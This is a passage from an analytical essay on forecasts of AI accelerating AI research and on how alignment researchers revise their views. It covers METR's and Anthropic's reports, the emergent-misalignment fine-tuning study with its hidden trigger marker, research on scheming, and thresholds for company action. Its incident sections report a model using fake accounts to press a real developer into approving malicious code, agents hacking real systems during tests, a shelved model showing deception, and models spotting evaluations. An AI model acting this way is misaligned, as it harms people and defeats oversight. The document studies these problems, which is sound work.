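2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the first has grown, the work must have grown by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
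3. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so after several months of fast progress the speed-up needed is higher still, maybe ten times.

Anthropic staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times in informal polls, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. Her result is very sensitive to the second step, where squaring turns a modest uncertainty into a large one.

### The November revision

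Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is about the same, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74.) That acceleration was five months ahead of the "AI 2027" story. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the boldest.

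All the authors now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Before the report, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

They made several simple extrapolations, such as continuing the recent improvement in AI's ability to choose promising experiments. Most of these put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group also used its existing model, with the same ranges of possible inputs, but kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of those futures reached the superhuman researcher by February 2027. The dates moved later when the group also required the speed-up to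 have been only 1.2 times in May.

Filtering simulations is a sound use of Bayes's rule if the model's structure is right. But a model that gave the outcome less than a 4% chance may have had the wrong structure, and the few simulations left after filtering may match November's figure for the wrong reasons. The group considered this and looked at changing the inputs and at changing the model, but it called its analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion about where it had gone wrong. It therefore revised its dates before it knew what had caused the error. That is defensible for people who think the matter is urgent, but it means they can't say whether the next forecast has the same fault.

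METR also reported an estimate rather than an observed outcome, so a forecaster has to consider how likely it was to be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she had given a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 15% of the time if it was not. The report should then raise her probability only to 18%. If the false-report rate were 3% instead of 15%, her probability should rise to 53%. Anthropic's redactions make it hard for anyone outside METR to tell which rate is closer to the truth. Someone who had never trusted the model's 4% should revise their forecast by more.

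Others had expected something like this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised mainly that so many people, including METR's staff, were surprised. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, but Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before the report. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano, who had underestimated AI in the Olympiad bet, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

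In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power. Many people had drawn both conclusions together.

### Tadepalli's objections

The researcher Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely accepted METR's findings. Two weeks later, Tadepalli argued in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people had shifted their views too far.

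His most important objection is that the report concerns only AI research. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything as one more research problem. People who expect that step to take many years usually say that AI will lack data from other kinds of work, and METR did not study whether it will. The objection removes much of the support for the 35–65% figure but does not affect the forecast for the superhuman researcher.

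Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out extra computing power for training but not for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental computing power from its usual level would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. On a logarithmic scale that is 31% of a doubling, more than the 20% or so that METR left for everything except AI. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its experimental computing power did double relative to trend, so this shows only that METR could be wrong.

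Tadepalli finds the self-reported gains implausible. Staff reported them by choosing emoji in a chat program. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times and overall progress only 10–12% faster.

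Those answers probably understate AI's total effect, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing two AI models rather than comparing AI with no AI. METR also treated the polls as very loose evidence. The objection therefore weakens Cotra's check on the estimate, and Tadepalli's own earlier explainer, more than it weakens the estimate itself. Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up, although its rivals were supposed to have better AI doing their research. He takes this as a further sign that AI's help is not yet decisive.

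Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that people keep revising their forecasts in the same direction. A calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she should make it now. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts three times in 2026, but three revisions would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four. Over a longer period, its forecasts have moved both ways. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when the story came out, and by the following winter his median for the automated coder alone had slipped to late 2029. Greenblatt also reported in 2025 that the fast progress he had considered possible had not happened. Tadepalli's complaint seems fairer when applied to people who reacted strongly to METR's report but had ignored results that showed slower progress.

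### Verifiable tasks and everything else

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the measurements behind many of these forecasts. He compared extrapolations from METR's tests with data on how AI performs real research work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what AI could complete at OpenAI and 41 times what it could complete at Google. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would only delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer over time.

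Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay of 10 November 2026. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They think how soon AI's effects arrive will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

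The record so far is compatible with that. Most forecasters, Todd included, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none, even though AI's test scores and revenue beat their forecasts. The AI Futures Project did forecast AI adoption, and its forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate. Personal-assistant agents struggled to gain widespread use, as its story had predicted, and OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than the story's figure. The project's dates for the three milestones are harder to check because, since August, they have been projections conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If development slowed somewhat in 2027, people could disagree about whether that condition had been met.

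### What the forecasters changed

| Revision | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, late 2025 | The speed of the trend, and equal proportions instead of equal steps | Parameter and method |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | The doubling time and the required length of task | Parameters |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Programmers' speed-up and revenue as new measures | Method |
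| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Simulations that match METR's estimate, and new extrapolations | Parameters and method |
| Todd, on mathematics | The expected gap between known answers and new ideas | Close to a core assumption |

The August change in method shifted the dates least but may prove the most useful, because it replaced a threshold nobody could justify with a quantity researchers can at least try to measure. It also made METR's later report easier to interpret.

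In all its revisions, the AI Futures Project kept the core assumption behind its story, that once AI automates AI research it will soon surpass people at everything else. METR's report made the automation of AI research look nearer but did not test whether the rest would soon follow. That will be tested if an AI company hands its research over to AI. Tadepalli's sceptics would then expect progress in law, medicine or management to lag well behind, while the AI Futures Project would expect it to follow within months or a few years.

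## Predictions about misaligned AI that failed, and what researchers concluded

Researchers who predicted how AI would misbehave mostly did so in essays and talks, without dates or probabilities, so their predictions are harder to check than forecasts of AI's test scores. Researchers still disagree about what some of those predictions were. Three common expectations now look at least partly wrong. Many researchers expected developers to struggle to put human values into a form that a machine could use. Many also expected AI to become dangerously capable in one abrupt leap, leaving nobody time to learn from mistakes. Most assumed that training a model on a narrow task would change little else about it.

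### Getting human values into a machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who won the Olympiad bet, helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. In a 2007 essay he imagined a device that grants wishes exactly as worded. If someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, the device may move her in a way that kills her. The wish leaves out her health and everything else the person cares about, and no list could cover it all.

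In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) collected MIRI's statements on value misspecification. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and he called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go.

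Prominent AI researchers outside MIRI had similar doubts. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. The doubt was reasonable, because leading systems then learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about what people want. Language models instead begin by learning from enormous amounts of human writing.

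Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should think alignment somewhat easier after seeing GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. His argument depends on separating three abilities:

| Ability | What MIRI expected, in Barnett's account | GPT-4 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what people value | Easy for a superintelligence | Fairly good |
| Tell people, in a form they can use, which outcomes are good | Hard | Nearly as good as an average person |
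| Care about those outcomes | Hard | Unknown |

Stating human values honestly takes more than understanding them, because an AI could understand them and still lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 answered ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett did not claim that the model cared about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He had always treated predicting human preferences and sharing them as separate problems, and thought only the second was hard. MIRI's record supports him. A technical agenda quoted by Barnett says it is not enough for a system to be smart enough to work out the intended goals, because developers must also build it to pursue them.

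Another reply was that a programmer could always have told a machine to phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this would solve alignment. But a person on the phone is slower than the machine and knows little about its situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system making the decision. The comparison still shows that good advice is useless if the machine has no reason to follow it.

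Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science in general. Both sides therefore agree that a forecast about the order in which abilities would arrive failed, but they disagree about how much this matters. Critics of MIRI think it matters a lot, because researchers can have AI systems reason in written English, which people can read and check. Bensinger thought such ideas were worth trying but did not solve a major part of the problem. Yudkowsky added that the success of deep learning, the method behind language models, was a large reason for pessimism because nobody understands well what happens inside these models.

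Barnett seems right about the history. Soares's statements show that MIRI expected difficulty both in specifying values and in making AI care about them. But the difficulty of specifying values was an auxiliary assumption. The core assumption was that a powerful AI will not care about people's values by default, and GPT-4 hardly tested it.

How much the failed assumption should reduce a researcher's pessimism depends on how hard she thinks the remaining problem is. Suppose developers must both specify values and make an AI care about them, and she gives them an independent 50% chance of failing at each. The overall probability of failure is then 75%. If she lowers the chance of failing to specify values to 10%, the total drops to 55%. If she had started with a 95% chance of failing to make the AI care, the same revision would only lower the total from 97.5% to 95.5%.

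### One leap and no second try

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted that one AI would at some point become far more capable than everything else, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He reasoned that an AI good enough at AI research would improve itself, and that each improvement would make it better at making the next. His *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) argues that this would be so dangerous because developers can test their methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone. They then have to rely on those methods the first time an AI is strong enough to do so, when a failure would leave nobody alive to correct them.

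AI has so far advanced through many versions from several competing companies. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher formerly at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, now finds alignment much less daunting because developers can survive repeated failures and learn from them. He thinks no new model will give its owner a decisive advantage, because new models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far followed a smooth trend. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, likewise says developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

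AI safety experts had never fully agreed on whether the transition to superhuman AI would be sudden. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports 17 interviews with such experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought a very fast transition was likely once AI could do most AI research, and one thought it unlikely. David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from nearly normal to having out-of-control superhuman AI in under a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so these figures probably understate support for a very fast transition.

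Steady progress up to 2025 is evidence against the prediction that AI capabilities would leap before AI could do AI research. It is much weaker evidence against a leap afterwards, because AI has only recently begun to speed up research noticeably. The leap Yudkowsky predicted also depended on AI improving itself, so his prediction has not clearly failed. But his 2008 description seemed to imply that rival companies were unlikely to spend years selling increasingly capable AI to the public, so he should be somewhat less confident in the rest of it.

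How quickly a model improves also doesn't determine whether people can recover from a mistake. A model that improves gradually could still do something irreversible, especially if its developers overlooked earlier signs of trouble.

Developers have corrected some mistakes. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after misalignment incidents in 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, also warns that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made its models better aligned or only taught them to do well on alignment tests. In the second case, developers may think they have corrected a mistake that they have only hidden.

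### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means giving it a little extra training to adapt it to a particular job. Most people assumed the effects would stay within that job, so hardly anyone had formally predicted it.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as its philosophical views or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice or praised Nazis. The original model gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20%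 partly reflects which questions they selected.

The researchers also ran comparisons to find the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did a model fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. The change therefore depended on both the flawed code and the fact that the assistant in the examples seemed to be harming someone who trusted it.

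In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers mostly when the request contained it. Testers who did not know about the marker would have thought the model was fine.

Before publishing, the team surveyed other researchers. They mixed their real results into a long list of possible ones and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results very surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the praise of Nazis. Because they answered before they knew which results were real, hindsight bias could not make the results seem obvious. But they rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or a likelihood ratio from their answers.

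The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing. Secretly giving people harmful code suits a malicious character, so the training makes the model act more like one in general. This also explains why the security class made a difference. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported evidence for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to such a character, and they restored the model's alignment by training it on a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

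Optimists can point out that this fault looked human, like a cartoon villain's, and was easy to repair. Some pessimists reply that they had always expected training to have strange effects that nobody could foresee. They deserve some credit for that, but less than if they had predicted this particular effect.

Suppose a pessimist had expected a strange effect and thought 50 kinds equally likely, giving the one that occurred a probability of 2%. Someone who was 98% sure of narrow effects, and spread the other 2% over the same 50 kinds, gave it 0.04%. The result favours the pessimist by 50 to 1. But if another researcher had reasoned about characters beforehand and given it 20%, the result would favour them over the pessimist by 10 to 1. The survey suggests that few researchers had done so.

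### The optimists of 2026 and their critics

Garriga-Alonso left his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer. He thinks current methods will be enough. The next month David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. For the new figure, he assumed no further progress on alignment. He said current models were better aligned than he had expected, and he hopes well-aligned AI can be used to supervise stronger AI.

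Leike, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt accept much of the good news. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods for weaknesses, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He would find it hard to choose between the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, and those of an average person. Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that simple ways of supervising AI had worked better than he expected.

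All three think the hard case is still untested. Leike says researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. People can now usually check an AI's work and correct it during training. When nobody can check the work, developers may reward an AI for work that only looks good. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability.

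The two groups' views, and Yudkowsky's, lead to these predictions:

| | While people can still check AI's work | When AI is far beyond people |
|---|---|---|
| Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple | It mostly behaves well, and developers fix its faults | Present methods, with AI helping to supervise AI, will probably be enough |
| Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt | It mostly behaves well, with some worrying faults | Present methods may fail |
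| Yudkowsky | It may seem to behave well | Present methods will fail, with fatal results |

The middle column is much the same for everyone, so good behaviour from today's models is weak evidence of who is right about the last column.

Dalrymple's revision is very large for the evidence available. The midpoint of his range for the probability of extinction fell from 45% to 6.5%, which divides the odds by about 12. The good behaviour of current models could justify that change on its own only if it were 12 times as likely when humanity is going to survive as when it is not. If someone gave such behaviour a 90% probability if humanity is going to survive and 50% if it is not, the ratio would be only 1.8. Dalrymple may have had several separate pieces of evidence or found a flaw in his earlier reasoning, neither of which this calculation includes.

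Some pessimists say the success of present training methods doesn't surprise them, because they expected the methods to seem to work for years. But few of them wrote down how capable a model would have to be before the methods failed. If the methods keep working as AI approaches human ability, that should reassure people more than success with GPT-4 did, because AI at that level could do much of the remaining alignment research. The view that everything will look fine until a sudden disaster could be true, but good behaviour in the meantime can hardly count as evidence against it.

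Hubinger at least drew his distinction before the good results came in. In the interviews of 2023–24, he had already called the point when AI can do AI research a critical threshold.

These researchers also mean different things by risk. Greenblatt has written that international cooperation and heavy spending on safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. That is close to Dalrymple's estimate, but Dalrymple's did not depend on any further progress on alignment. Russell thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. He and Greenblatt could both learn that alignment is easier than they thought and still worry about whether anyone will do the work.

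### Incidents in cybersecurity tests

In 2026, several AI models affected real people or systems during tests of their hacking skills. One of the most serious cases involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave it internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking by Anthropic's public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

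Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model that either AISI or Anthropic tested, and newer models behaved better. But XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models being able to tell they were being tested. Both explanations predict better test results, so the results alone cannot settle the question. The researchers would have to compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test with how it behaves when it does not.

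The case also bears on the argument about human values. In 2023 Barnett did not expect near-future AI to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron. Mythos 5 went to extreme lengths to complete an ordinary task with a clear goal, which looks a lot like Mickey's broom. If the model thought the developer was part of the exercise, it was missing a fact about its situation. If it knew it was deceiving a real person who would object, the case fits Yudkowsky's distinction between understanding what people want and caring about it.

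Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, which had a different cause. Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic told the US Congress in a letter that such incidents were "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from the letter, which AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed among his criticisms of the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed it could have been handled better.

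The letter was partly right. A model that attacks what it believes to be a simulated target is doing what the testers asked, and without the misconfiguration it would not have reached any real systems. But the misconfiguration does not explain how the model responded to any signs that the targets were real, which is the behavior that would reveal something about its goals. The explanation also does not apply to the AISI case, where the internet access was intentional.

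People who think developers can learn from mistakes can cite what happened next. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. In August OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, after one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing (summarized in X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). Pessimists can respond that the harm came first in each case, which is tolerable while the harm is small enough to repair.

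### Why an absence of disasters is weak evidence

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by pursuing goals of its own. But if today's models are not capable of causing one, the absence of a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not they are aligned (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it is not evidence about their alignment.

Smaller incidents would be more informative, if someone notices them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the four incidents caused by the configuration mistake. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of tests that also had access. Staff found that set only in August, while collecting records for METR.

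The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but a search that catches only 70% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). The staff also designed the new search after studying those four, so it may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

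In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that severe misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from many other kinds of misalignment. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, and tests of the current ones. The company rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

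Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the report that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

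The doubt about detection is the most important of these findings, because a reassuring result means little if the methods would have produced it whether or not the risk was low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is higher than the company says. If the risk is low, the company's methods will correctly indicate this 90% of the time.

| Chance that the methods would miss a higher risk | Outsider's probability of a higher risk after a reassuring result |
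|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 80% | 18% |

In the last row, the whole assessment has moved her estimate by only two percentage points. Tests can miss a fault, as shown by the fine-tuned model that misbehaved mostly when its input contained a marker. The Anthropic report lists similar limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

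The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers were judging the quality of the evidence, so their criticism does not show that the models were misaligned.

Their reason for accepting the low rating will also weaken with time. A company that has shown its models to be well aligned can reasonably expect later models built the same way to be fairly safe. But if the models are safe mainly because they cannot do enough damage, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and the weaker models' clean record will be of little help.

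## Deciding in advance how alignment researchers will respond

If each more capable model needs a new assessment, researchers can decide before each one what its results would change. Otherwise they will interpret the results already knowing which interpretation suits them. AI researchers and companies have tried writing down how they would revise their views, agreeing on a test with people who disagree with them, setting thresholds for action, and letting outsiders investigate.

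### Writing down what each outcome would change

An AI is scheming if it pretends to share its developers' goals while working against them. Ryan Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would do this. In January 2025 he published *How will we update about scheming?*, which described in numbers how he expected to change his mind. He considered evidence that might arrive before such AIs did, such as catching a model behaving badly or seeing it earn rewards by cheating. He also estimated the probability of scheming in several scenarios.

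Anyone can check such a list for consistency. A forecaster's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If Greenblatt saw a 60% chance of good results that would lower his probability from 25% to 5%, bad results would have to raise it to 55%, because 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.25. So a forecaster who expects good results and says they would greatly reassure her must also say that bad results would alarm her a lot.

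Deciding in advance works less well for evidence that nobody thought to list. For example, seven weeks after Greenblatt's post, Betley and colleagues published their surprising result about models trained on insecure code. A written rule can allow for such evidence by requiring people to estimate, before they discuss a new result with colleagues, how likely it was under each view.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes a revision that a researcher made without a written rule. The estimated probability that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold will scheme fell from about 25% to about 15%, partly because most of the cheating seen in current models is not of a kind that favours schemers. This change divides the odds by 1.9, so the new considerations should be nearly twice as likely if those AIs will not scheme as if they will. But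 25% is only what the researcher "might have guessed in 2022". If the guess then was really 20%, the fall to 15% divides the odds by only 1.4. A dated note from 2022 would have shown what the guess was.

### Agreeing on a test with opponents

A researcher working alone can choose tests that her own view is likely to pass. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to prevent this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design the tests together. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people with very different views of the risk from AI. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Both groups read background material, discussed it, and looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates of the likelihood of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

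| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Both groups moved slightly towards each other, but many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason. The questions they found explained little of their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Finding them would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and the concerned group would worry less if nobody found them after several more years of progress. The participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of 20.

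The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would have severe effects on humanity within a thousand years, such as extinction or a large fall in population, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, and the answer to a question that must be resolved by 2030 could provide little evidence about later decades.

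The exercise is still useful when it finds no decisive test, because each side learns not to expect the next few years to prove it right. With only 22 participants, though, it may have missed better questions. The participants also chose their questions before AI was noticeably speeding up AI research, so a new attempt might do better.

### Thresholds that trigger action

Companies can act on a test result before researchers agree about what it means. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for research accelerated by AI. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI's contribution, rather than extra computing power or some other input, caused the change.

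Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quote what Anthropic wrote about this threshold over about three months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research is much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version of the report | The best estimate is just below 2, but the true figure could plausibly be higher |
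| Early November | Filing for its stock-market listing | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Amended filing | It has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The two August versions are harder to excuse. METR's staff, who had read the private version, calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. They suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

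A warning should give a company time to prepare, and acting on expected progress does that. But expected progress is a forecast, which can be wrong. Here the company that made the forecast also decided when it was strong enough to act on. A factor of 2 was well inside METR's range for the acceleration of Anthropic's test scores, so measurement could not settle the matter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

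Stating the threshold as a probability would help. If METR's estimate of 1.9 and its 95% range are treated as roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was about a 40% chance that test scores were rising more than twice as fast. A policy that required action once that chance passed 20% would have required it here, and nobody would have had to argue about whether 1.9 is close enough to 2.

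On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. Shelving a finished model is expensive, so the decision is better evidence that OpenAI takes its alignment tests seriously than a written promise would be.

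The rule itself is harder to identify. Outsiders cannot judge from the phrase "high levels of deception" how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, passed by a wide margin. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outrunning safety. That standard depends on the company's own judgment, which may change from one month to the next under commercial pressure.

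Blocking a release also doesn't prevent harm during development. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to secure its systems. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that models must pass before staff can use them.

Anthropic's threshold is more clearly defined than OpenAI's standard, but meeting it seems to have less effect on what the company builds. Before Anthropic met it, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the company would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Anthropic wants the law to deal with this, and White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee on 4 December that Dario Amodei had proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company may have good reasons not to stop alone, but it should say beforehand what it will do when it reaches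 its threshold.

### Letting outsiders investigate

Outsiders can check whether a company has crossed a line it set for itself. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, equipment and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove sensitive details. In its November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

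OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Its four embedded assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Using four groups makes it less likely that all of them will miss the same fault. But if each examines a different subject, no group checks another's conclusions, and some subjects may go unexamined.

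Outside reviews have already exposed weak arguments. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but would probably have rejected it on the company's evidence alone. It thought a staff survey that Anthropic relied on was weak evidence, and noticed that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". The error was small, but readers could not have found it from the public report.

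Redaction has become a bigger problem since then. METR could say in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Anthropic's redactions in November went much further. White refused to give Parliament the full version of that report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The evidence that best shows how a company is speeding up its research is also likely to be the most useful to its competitors. A second evaluator could examine the full evidence and say publicly whether it agreed with METR, without revealing the details.

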